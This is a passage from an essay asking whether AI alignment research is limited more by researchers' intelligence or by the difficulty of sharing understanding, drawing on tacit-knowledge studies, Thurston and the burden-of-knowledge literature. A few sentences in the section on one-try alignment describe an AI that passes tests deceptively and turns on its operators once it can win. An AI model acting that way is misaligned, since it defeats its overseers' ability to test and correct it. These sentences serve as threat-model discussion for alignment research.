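Better individual judgement is one way to get there, and requiring three reviewers to agree is another. If their errors are independent, all three accept 2.7% of the false solutions and 73% of the real ones, and an accepted solution is real 59% of the time. If the reviewers share the same blind spot, the second and third add almost nothing. So whether people can judge solutions depends on how able each person is, how similar their mistakes are, and how many convincing false solutions there are. Nobody can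 count those false solutions, because some may have flaws that nobody has noticed.

### Feedback in alignment and in capabilities research

In the comments under Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 post *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, Benson-Tilsen compared alignment with capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems able to do more. He thinks alignment is harder mainly because its feedback is much worse. A developer can easily see whether a new model does better on a task than the last one, but it is harder to see whether a system will keep pursuing a given aim as it becomes much smarter, since the smarter system does not exist yet.

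Better feedback reduces the ability needed to solve a problem. For example, a combination lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion combinations, and a thief who learns nothing until it opens may have to try all of them. If each dial clicks at the right digit, he needs at most 100 tries, so an ordinary thief can open the lock. Without the clicks, a very clever thief might still open it by working out how the owner thinks.

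Retries have a similar effect. Suppose each attempt to align a powerful system has a 10% chance of success, and the developers survive their failures. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. To have the same chance with only one attempt, they need a method that is 88% likely to work. Benson-Tilsen concludes that problems with only one try especially need theory and foresight, since developers can't rely on trial and error.

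This argument depends on whether alignment allows only one try. Many alignment researchers expect AI systems to improve gradually, with visible misbehaviour and smaller accidents long before any system could kill everyone. They therefore expect researchers to get many tries and learn from each. Yudkowsky answers that some faults appear only once a system is dangerous. For example, a system has little reason to turn on its operators until it can win, and one that understands its tests can pass them deceptively. If he is right, experiments on weaker systems will reveal many faults but possibly not the fatal ones. Measuring researchers' ability would not settle this dispute, because it is about how AI systems will develop.

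Benson-Tilsen also described himself as really smart but, as far as he could tell, "too dumb to even really get started" on alignment. He had worked with people smarter than himself who also seemed to be failing completely. He did not expect readers to give this experience much weight. He did not think intelligence was all that mattered, but he believed that people below some threshold make no real progress.

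A researcher who makes no progress cannot easily tell whether he is below the threshold or the problem lacks feedback that would reward an able person's work. Benson-Tilsen added that working through wrong preconceptions and bad ideas apparently takes years, and that he and nearly everyone he worked with had to do it to understand the problem at all. People who blame the difficulty of sharing understanding have a similar complaint, since if each newcomer must spend years escaping the same mistakes, those who have already escaped them have not managed to pass on how.

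His article makes two more general arguments. One is that people are "still bottlenecked on ideas". Nobody knows how to build aligned AI, how to persuade almost everyone to hold off building dangerous AI for a century, or how to cure cancer, and getting ideas takes brainpower. But this does not show that these problems need more brainpower most. Cancer research also waits on slow trials, funding and patients, and we cannot tell from the shortage of cures which of these is the limit.

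Benson-Tilsen's other argument is a reversal test, which he takes from Bostrom. Making people less smart presumably wouldn't reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. He says this isn't really a proof, but it is a reasonable argument that more intelligence would help at least somewhat. The same test also applies to sharing understanding. Making researchers explain themselves worse would not reduce the risk, and the present quality of explanation is unlikely to be ideal. Since the test supports improving both, it cannot show which one is the limiting factor.

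### A field that selects for easy problems

John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), says that most alignment researchers resemble the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. They work on problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not humanity's survival depends on solving them. He takes this as given, refers readers elsewhere for the case, and explains how it could have happened.

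He imagines two new researchers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its sensors have been fooled. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another area. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, although nobody can easily measure whether his work makes anyone safer.

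Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year 80% of those on hard problems leave, compared with 20% of those on easy ones. After three years, on average, fewer than one person is left on the hard problems and about 26 on the easy ones. This calculation doesn't depend on how able the newcomers were. A very able person who needed five years to produce anything would probably lose their funding like everyone else.

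Wentworth thinks ability matters in a second way, through what he calls flinching away. A newcomer, Carol, notices that tampered sensors would hide the failures she wants to correct. She wonders for a few seconds whether she could do without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and returns to an easier problem. Afterwards she justifies the switch, for example by saying that her work will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that arguing with this justification would do little good, because she would find another, and that she needs to be able to see a place to start.

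He says that physicists do tend to find footholds immediately once they understand the hard parts. He puts the necessary level of "smarts and technical knowledge" at roughly that of a physics postdoc. He blames the field's recruiting, which has relied on effective altruism student clubs and brought in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates.

This is very different from saying that alignment needs more intelligence than anyone has. Universities award thousands of physics doctorates every year, so on Wentworth's account enough able people exist but work on other things, and his remedy is to recruit them. He also requires knowledge, and says he has tried to train people and found no substitute for years of technical study. Such study is a way of sharing understanding, though of physics and mathematics rather than of alignment.

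Contrary to the usual advice to share more, he wants the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that the field's habits don't pull them towards easy work. If he is right about those habits, closer contact with present researchers could make newcomers worse at alignment. But his evidence is mostly his own impressions of the people he has met. He says that physicists at one theory conference were making progress on the hard problems, but gives no test that would convince someone who disagrees with him about which problems are hard.

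### Raising human intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares propose several things to pursue after governments have shut down frontier AI development, and they currently find human intelligence amplification the most promising. They expect that solving alignment would take a large number of enhanced researchers years or decades. They reject amplification as a plan for surviving a breakthrough in, say, 2028 or 2032, because even people much smarter than Einstein probably could not solve alignment under the pressure of a race. They are unsure that amplification would work at all, but they are more confident that it deserves much more investment than it gets.

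Benson-Tilsen, again writing as tsvibt, lists the main methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He expects germline engineering to work. In this method, parents have a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with higher IQ. Editing such variants into adults' brain cells would raise intelligence less, perhaps by two or three standard deviations at best, because many of the genes have their effect before adulthood. Implants could add connections within a brain or between two brains, but present ones provide fewer than 10,000, and he thinks a million or more may be necessary. Current electrodes also kill more nerve cells than they record. Surgeons might transplant 100 million or more new nerve cells, or scientists might copy a whole brain into a computer and improve the copy. He considers copying a brain especially dangerous because partial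 success could speed up AI and the resulting mind might have distorted values.

He wants there to be many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, a level that one person in a trillion would reach by chance. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so if intelligence follows a bell curve, there has probably never been one. History therefore provides no clear test of his claim. Every discovery so far came from people below that level, and the problems that might need someone above it are all still unsolved, along with many that need something else.

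The arithmetic for germline engineering uses a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The score he cites explains a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 (the square root of 0.12). He rounds this down to one third. Raising the score by 10 standard deviations should therefore raise expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. That is an enormous change, but for someone starting at the average it is less than half of the seven standard deviations needed. Better scores or highly able parents could make up some of the rest. The calculation also assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond the range found in living people, and some of what the score predicts may come from family circumstances rather than genes.

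The delay is at least as serious. Benson-Tilsen guessed, in a comment under his *HIA and X-risk part 2*, that the technical work might take 5 or 10 years with something like $200 million to $1 billion. The children would then have to grow up, and a commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimated that an enhanced child would take 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Together, these estimates give 25 to 35 years. Another commenter guessed about 50, reasoning that regulators would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood before allowing larger changes. The post's answer is that amplification arriving ten years sooner still reduces the risk if dangerous AI is 40 or 50 years away.

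So the plan needs a long halt, which would also give ordinary researchers several decades to teach newcomers, bring in physicists and work through the hard problems. To show that intelligence is the limiting factor, the plan's defenders have to argue that unenhanced people would still fail with that extra time.

### A textbook from the future

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky conceded that none of the difficulties was impossible for "merely human science and engineering", given 100 years and unlimited retries. He worried that time was limited and that the first attempt had to work. On this account, ability is the limit only because people lack the time and retries that normally make up for limited ability.

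In the same list, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook arriving from a century in the future, containing all the simple ideas that really work. He thinks people could probably use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months. If he is right, people alive now could understand a solution but have not discovered it. Better communication between researchers would not supply the textbook's ideas unless those ideas already exist in scattered pieces.

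But a textbook supplies more than ideas. The people who wrote it have found the solution, checked it, and spent years learning how to explain it. We can separate these kinds of help by imagining that something other than a textbook arrives.

| What arrives | What researchers still have to do | If they fail, the limit is |
|---|---|---|
| The textbook, known to be correct | Learn it and apply it | Ability to follow a good explanation |
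| The textbook, among nineteen convincing false ones | Pick out the right one | Judgement |
| The discoverers' private notes, known to be correct | Work out what they mean | Transmission |

Yudkowsky's guess of six months concerns the first row. Someone could agree with it and still expect researchers to choose the wrong book in the second case, or to spend thirty years on the notes in the third. A real discovery would probably arrive as rough notes from someone others have no special reason to believe. So if one accepts the guess, the thought experiment is good evidence that people need a discovery, but it doesn't show that they would recognise or understand one.

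Yudkowsky's own example comes from machine learning. Each unit in a neural network passes its signal through a function. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that weakens the training signal as it travels back through many layers. A simpler function, the ReLU, works much better. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The field took that long to adopt it even though a schoolchild can understand it.

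The delay was mostly in adoption, however. Kunihiko Fukushima used the same function in a network for recognising visual features in 1969, about forty years before it became standard. Few people had a reason to prefer it until they could train deep networks and measure the difference. The example supports Yudkowsky's point that a good idea can be simple and still take decades to catch on. It also suggests that some of the ideas in the future textbook could already be published, without any experiment yet to show that they matter.

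### A high bar for one person and a hard problem for society

Benson-Tilsen believes that people need considerably more brainpower to begin making progress on alignment than on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly everything a person can. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post shared the guess but argued that the intelligence an inventor needs is only weak evidence of how hard a problem is for society. In the commenter's view, the work of Newton, James Clerk Maxwell (who wrote down the laws of electromagnetism) and Claude Shannon (who founded information theory) probably demanded more intelligence than helping to invent a decent steam engine or rocket. But steam engines and rockets were harder for society to produce, because they took more hours of work and probably more frustration and personal risk.

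Benson-Tilsen agreed with the distinction. He guessed that alignment is both kinds of problem at once, like Maxwell's equations and like rockets.

This answer makes his position more plausible but weakens the case that intelligence is the only limiting factor. If alignment resembles rocketry, hundreds of people must understand the central insight well enough to build on it, and most of them will be less able than the person who had it. Even Maxwell's equations took more than one person, since he built on years of experiments by Michael Faraday, who lacked the mathematics to express his results.

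The psychologist Simonton (2016) suggests that a first-rate scientist today may need more raw ability than a genius did during the scientific revolution. He asks whether Laplace or Maxwell would have been bright enough to master the mathematics of superstring theory, an attempt at a single theory of all the forces of nature. He offers this only as a possibility, and even if it is true, it doesn't apply neatly to alignment. String theorists need exceptional ability partly because they must first absorb centuries of physics, whereas alignment is young and has much less established theory to learn. Benson-Tilsen would have to argue that alignment is hard because it lacks such theory.

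### Numbers in place of ability

Some people think that more researchers can substitute for more able ones. They say physicists would have found general relativity without Einstein once better instruments had produced enough anomalies. One of them argued that alignment made far more progress between 2022 and 2024 than between 2005 and 2015, and that a good part of the difference came from having more people. Benson-Tilsen has the opposite impression, that extra resources speed up capabilities research but barely help alignment. Neither offers a measure of progress that the other would accept.

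The usual reply is that some problems do not divide well, just as some computations run hardly any faster on a thousand processors than on one. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the size of the effect. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and N workers share the rest perfectly, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, 1,000 workers finish 9.9 times as fast as one. If half must be, they finish about twice as fast, and a million workers would not be noticeably faster. A more capable person could speed up the sequential part, which extra people cannot. But if that part consists of waiting for experiments to finish, greater ability helps only by making some of the experiments unnecessary, as Einstein's did.

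Adding researchers also doesn't help if none of them is intelligent enough to do the work. The argument for enhancing human intelligence therefore holds only if a large part of alignment research has to be done sequentially, or if the research requires more intelligence than anyone alive has. Wentworth estimates that a physics postdoc can make initial progress, which contradicts the second possibility, at least for the early stages.

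Even where ability matters, tests may not measure the right kind. A commenter under *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and observed that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Others pointed out that the estimate was too high because it assumed an average IQ of 100 for the whole world, but even a million would be far more than the number working on the problem. The commenter concluded that strategic competence, or skill at working out what matters and acting on it, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replied that such competence probably requires both high ability and other traits that nobody has identified, and that a higher IQ still helps people with those traits a lot. If he is right, enhancement would need to produce the other traits too, or create so many able people that some have them by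 chance.

More intelligence would also speed up other research. Benson-Tilsen lists this among the possible harms of intelligence amplification, though he does not endorse every item on his list. Speculative research on new kinds of AI relies heavily on difficult ideas, so it might gain more from able people than most fields do. Alignment research could then move faster and still not finish before such AI is built, in which case the added intelligence would not have made anyone safer.

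### Handing the problem to someone else

When a questioner asked Yudkowsky how enhanced people would solve alignment, he answered that they could solve it however they liked, once they had stopped counting on things that sometimes fail. He said he had guesses of his own, but any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder". One objection was that hardly any twentieth-century physicist could have derived quantum mechanics or relativity alone, yet many did useful work once others had laid the foundations. Founding a field and building on it take different skills, and requiring everyone to be capable of founding one would have excluded most of the people who made modern physics. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had already published over a million words on his approach, with results they themselves called mixed.

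Other critics said Yudkowsky had reinvented the AI companies' plan of leaving alignment to smarter successors, with enhanced people in place of AI systems. They considered his version worse because developers can inspect and control an AI system in ways that nobody would accept for a person. They also asked why one could assume that people keep good values as they become more intelligent, but not assume something similar about machines.

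Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced people differ from AI systems because they would have essentially the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and the smartest people alive share the basic kindness of other people. An AI system able to solve alignment would, in their view, be smart enough to be dangerous before anyone knew what its goals were, and nobody could check its proposals. They accept that a group of enhanced researchers might try to seize power, but think good institutions could manage that risk if the researchers start out visibly altruistic and their intelligence rises slowly.

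This is a fair answer about motives, since people have long experience of living with others who are cleverer than they are. But somebody still has to judge when a group has been enhanced enough to trust its own solution. The obvious test is to give its members hard problems with known answers and see whether their confidence matches their success, but even a perfect record would not show how well they perform on a problem whose answer nobody can check. Yudkowsky himself warned in 2022 that geniuses from fields with quick, clear feedback might not do equally good work without it. Developers have the same problem when they want to rely on an AI system for a task that differs from the tests it has passed.

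Unless the enhanced researchers were in charge, they would also have to explain their solution to governments and ordinary scientists and persuade them that it was safe to use. Their audience would be further below them in ability than any scientist's audience has ever been.

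## Why understanding is hard to pass on

People fail to pass on what they know even to equally able colleagues, for several reasons. A more intelligent learner would overcome some of these obstacles but not others.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at half the speed the turn must be four times as sharp. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and it would not help a beginner, who has no time to apply it while falling.

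The sociologist Harry Collins looked for the same thing in physics. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. It was difficult to send an even electrical discharge through gas at atmospheric pressure, because electricity tends to jump across in a single arc. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

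Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories and later at the North American ones that had helped them. Many articles on the laser existed by then, but nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. People twice tried to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

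Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* describes one detail that the articles about the laser left out. A circuit diagram shows a capacitor and an electrode joined by a line. People who worked from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a long wire up to the electrode. The wire had too much inductance (opposition to changes in current) for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory saw that a metal frame held the capacitor close to the electrode.

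This detail could have been stated in one sentence, but the articles left it out because people did not realise that it mattered. People also overestimated the importance of other details. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very accurate machining, which one laboratory found impossible. Another laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American laboratory built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

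Some scientists withheld information deliberately. The British universities were competing, and their scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for others to do it. This secrecy weakens the case as evidence of tacit knowledge, because scientists who wanted to help might have published usable instructions. Collins doesn't claim that building the laser from written sources is impossible. He also chose to study a new experimental technique because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there. He argues that theorists depend on tacit knowledge too, but he didn't study any theorists.

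### What Glasgow learned from Moscow

Collins later studied a transfer in which the experts were trying to help. Physicists who detect gravitational waves want mirrors made of a material with a high quality factor, or Q, because such a material loses little energy with each vibration and so rings for a long time. A group at Moscow State University had reported a Q of up to 400 million for sapphire. At that value, the amplitude of a crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second would take about 37 minutes to halve. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that nobody in the West got above about 50 million for about 20 years.

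The method is to hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and measure how quickly the vibration decays. Energy leaks away through the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week. They still did not get a high value, but when he returned in June 1999 they passed 100 million after another week. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present, which showed that the knowledge had passed to the Glasgow group.

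| | Glasgow's earlier practice | What the visitor did |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Pumped for about two and a half hours before every run | Pumped for half as long, and saved the best vacuum for final runs |
| Suspension | Comparable in length to that of a full-scale detector | As short as possible |
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk |
| Grease | A laboratory grease | Pork fat, or grease from his own skin |
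| Same result several times | Tempted to accept it as the answer | Kept making tiny changes for days |

The Moscow group had already published some of this. Their book recommended pork fat and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily assume the drawing was not to scale. Other points were harder to write down. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. The experimenters had no unit for the right amount and learned to judge it by looking at the band the thread left on the crystal.

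The visits also gave the Glasgow team a reason to persevere. They once spent three weeks testing a piece of sapphire that the visitor had left behind, trying 20 suspensions, and never got a result above about 20 million. The visitor then checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. If they had not worked beside him, they might well have concluded that the Russian results were wrong. Collins suggests that scientists should report how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now, so that others know how long to keep trying.

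Personal contact was not strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported its own replication in July 1999. But the Western laboratories had failed for many years without such contact. They knew they were failing because the crystal stopped ringing too soon. Someone who misunderstands a theoretical idea in alignment may have nothing comparable to alert them to the mistake.

### Steps that the speaker no longer notices

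Even an expert who could put everything they know into words may not see which words a listener needs. Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the claim being explained. If a listener has a 90% chance of following each step, they have an 81% chance of following a two-step argument and a 12% chance of following a twenty-step one. An expert who has taken the same steps for years may experience all twenty as one or two, and be surprised when the listener gets lost.

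Elizabeth Newton measured this kind of surprise in her Stanford doctoral dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions* (1990). She asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while listeners tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise about half the songs, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. The dissertation is best known from retellings such as Defense Industry Daily's *Innovation and the “Curse of Knowledge”*.

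The tappers could not help hearing the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocks. With only three successes the true rate is uncertain, but it was probably below about 7%, far below 50%. The task is extreme, however, because tapping removes the melody, and a researcher who explains an idea in words leaves out much less.

*Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger et al., 2005) describes an experiment in which people wrote or spoke statements that were either serious or sarcastic. They predicted that both readers and listeners would identify the tone about 78% of the time. Listeners were right 73% of the time, but readers only 56%, little better than guessing. The senders expected email to work as well as speech because they knew what tone they intended. Researchers have the same disadvantage when they write papers, and unlike speakers, they can't see when their audience looks puzzled.

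### Thurston's two fields

Understanding is hard to pass on even in mathematics, where people write down their definitions and proofs. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argues that what mathematicians most need from one another is an understanding of why a result is true, which a proof can fail to give them. His example is the derivative. One can think of it as the slope of a curve, as a speed, or as what a curve looks like under a very powerful microscope. The formal definition covers all of these, but a student who knows only the definition may not think of it in any of these ways.

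He says that experts in the same subfield can often explain the solution of an important problem to each other in minutes. Explaining it in a talk takes an hour, and reading it in a paper of 15 or 20 pages takes hours or days. In conversation, people draw, gesture and ask about whatever they don't follow. In a paper, the author translates ideas into symbols and the reader has to translate them back.

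In 1980 Thurston explained one of his proofs at a workshop for mathematicians from several subfields. Topologists could understand some parts in two minutes, while analysts would have needed an hour's lecture to begin to follow them. For other parts, the reverse was true. The difference must have come from what each group already knew, because a difference in ability would have made the same group slower on every part. This is unusually good evidence that background can matter more than ability, though it comes from Thurston's memory and his times are approximate.

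His essay also compares two periods of his career. As a graduate student he worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. He quickly proved several major theorems and published them in the usual dense style, relying on background that few readers had. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field and mathematicians were advising their students not to enter it. Thurston blamed the difficulty of learning the subject from his papers and the lack of opportunities for others to get credit for theorems, rather than a shortage of interesting problems.

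He then turned to three-dimensional spaces and conjectured that all of them can be cut into pieces that each have one of a small number of standard geometries. He proved this for a large class of spaces, but this time he concentrated on teaching people how he thought about the subject. He sent course notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and left some results for others to publish. By 1994 many mathematicians were working in the area. By contrast, he believed that few people still understood foliations as well as mathematicians had when he was working on them. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes his later remark that mathematics exists only in a living community of mathematicians, which fits what happened in both fields.

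Thurston changed both how he explained his work and how much credit he left for others between his first and second subjects, so we cannot tell which change kept people in the field. He was also more famous by the time of the second subject, which may itself have been richer. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) gives an explanation close to Thurston's own, that mathematicians choose problems on which they expect a "contact of minds" with an audience.

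Thurston was also defending himself in his essay, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote it often forget this. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work on three-dimensional spaces as a warning, writing that his incompletely published proof became "a roadblock rather than an inspiration" for many investigators. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they accepted that he had found weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but still insisted that proofs belong in the written record. Shared ways of thinking do not help a newcomer who needs to check a particular step and cannot find it written down.

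Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2002 and 2003, using an approach that Richard Hamilton had started and that was very different from Thurston's. Thurston had posed a question that many people understood and cared about, but answering it still depended on a rare individual with different methods.

### Explanation as unpaid work

Thurston spent years on notes and lectures that he knew would not earn him the most credit. Most researchers are not in a position to do this. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter compare the poor explanations that pile up as a result to the shortcuts programmers take, which save time at first but make more work for everyone later.

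Olah and Carter give a simple formula for the cost. If N people are trying to understand each other, each has to write one explanation but read N − 1. As an invented example, suppose a field has 100 researchers, and each spends 40 hours writing up an idea and 10 hours understanding each of the other 99 ideas. That comes to 40 + 99 × 10 = 1,030 hours per person. If doubling the time spent writing halves the time readers need, the total falls to 80 + 99 × 5 = 575 hours. With nine researchers, the extra effort would only break even, so a small group can get by with poor explanations more easily than a large one. They think that people respond to the growing cost by specialising, and the field then breaks into groups that no longer understand each other.

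In the larger field, each author would spend an extra 40 hours to save other people 495 hours. Everyone would gain if every author did this, but an author who does it alone only loses time. Olah and Carter say many people would like to do this work anyway, and blame the lack of jobs, training and recognition for why it doesn't get done more. They don't think less skilled writers could take it over, because a good explanation often changes the idea and can take as much understanding as the original discovery.

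Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) describes one attempted remedy, the journal Distill, which Olah and others founded to publish clear, interactive articles on machine learning. Its editors suspended it in 2021, citing burnout among the volunteers who ran it. The journal gave people who explain research a place to publish, but it could not pay them or make universities consider their articles when hiring.

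### Faraday, Maxwell and a new notation

Sometimes an idea spreads badly because nobody has invented a good way to write it down. From the 1830s Michael Faraday, who had little schooling, explained electricity and magnetism by lines of force filling the space around magnets and charges. Many mathematical physicists were unimpressed, since they had formulas that gave the right numbers by treating charges and currents as acting on each other directly across empty space. In 1855 the astronomer George Airy dismissed lines of force as "vague and varying" compared with such formulas.

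James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday closely and decided that Faraday had been thinking mathematically all along, though without the usual symbols. In a paper of 1856 he described Faraday's lines of force with the mathematics of a flowing fluid. Faraday was grateful, but asked him in a letter whether mathematicians could also express their conclusions in common language, so that experimenters could use them. By 1865 Maxwell had twenty equations. Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught former telegraph operator, reduced them in the 1880s to the four that students now learn.

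People tell this story to show that a good idea can go unused until somebody translates it. The difficulty of sharing the idea was certainly an obstacle, since physicists had been able to read Faraday for more than twenty years. But Airy objected to lines of force because he saw no advantage in them over formulas that already worked, not because he couldn't understand them. His objection was reasonable until somebody made lines of force precise.

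Besides translating Faraday's ideas into mathematics, Maxwell added a term that was not in Faraday's work, for the magnetic field that a changing electric field produces. With that term, the equations predicted waves that travel at the speed of light, which suggested that light was such a wave. Faraday's readers included most of the leading physicists in Britain, but only William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had made a serious start on the mathematics before Maxwell. So the case supports the view that alignment needs rare ability at least as well as the view that it needs better ways to share understanding.

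But once Maxwell and Heaviside had done this work, nobody had to repeat it. Ordinary engineers could learn the equations and use them to design radio equipment. If alignment has a Faraday, the field may need only one exceptional translator. We cannot infer from history how often such a translator appears, because someone like Faraday whose ideas nobody translated would probably be forgotten.

### The burden of knowledge

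Good notation helps newcomers learn faster, but each generation also adds to what they have to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”* (2009) that inventors can respond by studying longer or by learning a narrower area. If they specialize, they need partners who know the rest.

Jones tested this on US patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Each decade, the age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 or 0.7 years, the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17%, and inventors became about 6% less likely to switch fields between patents. His model also predicts that people in fields with more to learn will specialise more and work in larger teams, but will not study longer, because they would choose other careers unless the pay made up for the extra study. The differences between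 fields fitted these predictions.

Each trend could have other causes. Inventors might start later because employers demand more degrees, and teams might grow because remote collaboration has become easier. Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb found in *Restructuring Research* (2008) that universities collaborated more after joining Bitnet, an early computer network. Some of the growth in teams therefore comes from easier communication rather than a heavier burden of knowledge.

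Agrawal, Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis tried to separate these explanations in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016). Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead in some subfields, and much of their work became available in the West only when the Soviet Union collapsed. Mathematicians in those subfields then had more to learn, while the difficulty of communicating changed in much the same way for everyone. Teams grew more in those subfields than in others, as Jones's theory predicts. But many Soviet mathematicians also emigrated, and George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) found that Americans working on similar topics then published less, apparently because they had to compete for jobs and attention. That competition could also have encouraged people to team up.

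The burden can also get lighter. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011), Jones and Bruce Weinberg examined when Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work. In physics, the share who did it by age 30 rose to a peak of 31% in 1923, when young physicists were creating quantum mechanics, and fell almost to zero by the end of the century. A plausible reason for the rise is that the new theory made much of the older physics unnecessary for work at the frontier. Alignment has little settled theory, so if newcomers take years to become useful, the amount of established knowledge is probably not the main reason.

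### What a more able learner would change

Greater reasoning ability would help most with inferential distance. An able reader can fill in steps that the author left out and notice when an explanation does not make sense. Greater ability would also lighten the burden of knowledge. Finishing training in six years instead of eight would offset the delay that Jones measured over about three decades. With enough ability, a reader might do what Maxwell did and find a clear form for an idea that its discoverer could not express.

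Greater intelligence could have helped with only some of the problems in building the laser. A cleverer physicist working from the circuit diagram might have calculated that a long wire would spoil the discharge, but could not have deduced what rival laboratories were hiding. The Glasgow team probably understood the physics of the suspension as well as their visitor did, but they did not know how much grease to use or how many days to keep trying.

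More ability would not have helped Newton's listeners much either, because the same taps fit many songs. It also would not have removed the gaps at Thurston's workshop, where everyone was already an able mathematician. Poor explanations would do less damage if readers were smarter, but that would not get anyone paid to write better ones, and authors might take even less care if they knew their readers could cope.

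More intelligent people might also be harder to learn from. They may take longer steps in their reasoning, and so leave larger gaps in their explanations without noticing. If only a few researchers became more intelligent, they could communicate better with each other but worse with everyone else.

Evidence that alignment researchers fail to understand each other would therefore not be enough to decide whether to spend money on teachers or on raising intelligence. Either could help if they fail because arguments are long and readers lose track of them. But if the crucial knowledge is never written down, researchers need to work in the same room.

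## Whether groups recognise and combine correct answers

Researchers working in the same room can still reject a colleague's correct answer. Psychologists have used puzzles with known solutions to study when groups accept a correct answer. They call a problem demonstrable to the degree that someone with the correct answer can show the others that it is correct.

Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for this in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (1986):

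1. The members agree on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic or logic.
2. They have enough information to find the answer within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know the system well enough to recognise a correct solution when they see one.
4. The member with the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The river-crossing puzzle in Shaw's experiment meets all four conditions, but alignment may meet none of them. Researchers disagree about what would count as a solution, and some of the information they need may come only from systems nobody has built yet. People who think the field is limited by intelligence expect its members to misjudge a correct solution even if someone explains it well, while those who blame the difficulty of sharing understanding expect the discoverer to explain it badly or run out of time.

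### One right member among several wrong ones

The Wason selection task is a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose E and 4, or E alone. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could break it.

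In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this task to students. Between 70% and 80% of those who discussed it in small groups solved it, compared with 10% to 20% of those who worked alone. At those individual rates, a group of five or six has a 41% to 74% chance of including someone who can solve the task alone. So nearly every group with such a person must have accepted the correct answer, and some groups without one probably found it through discussion.

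In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) studied how a group member with the correct answer gets the group to accept it. In their puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that they can't tell. The correct answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

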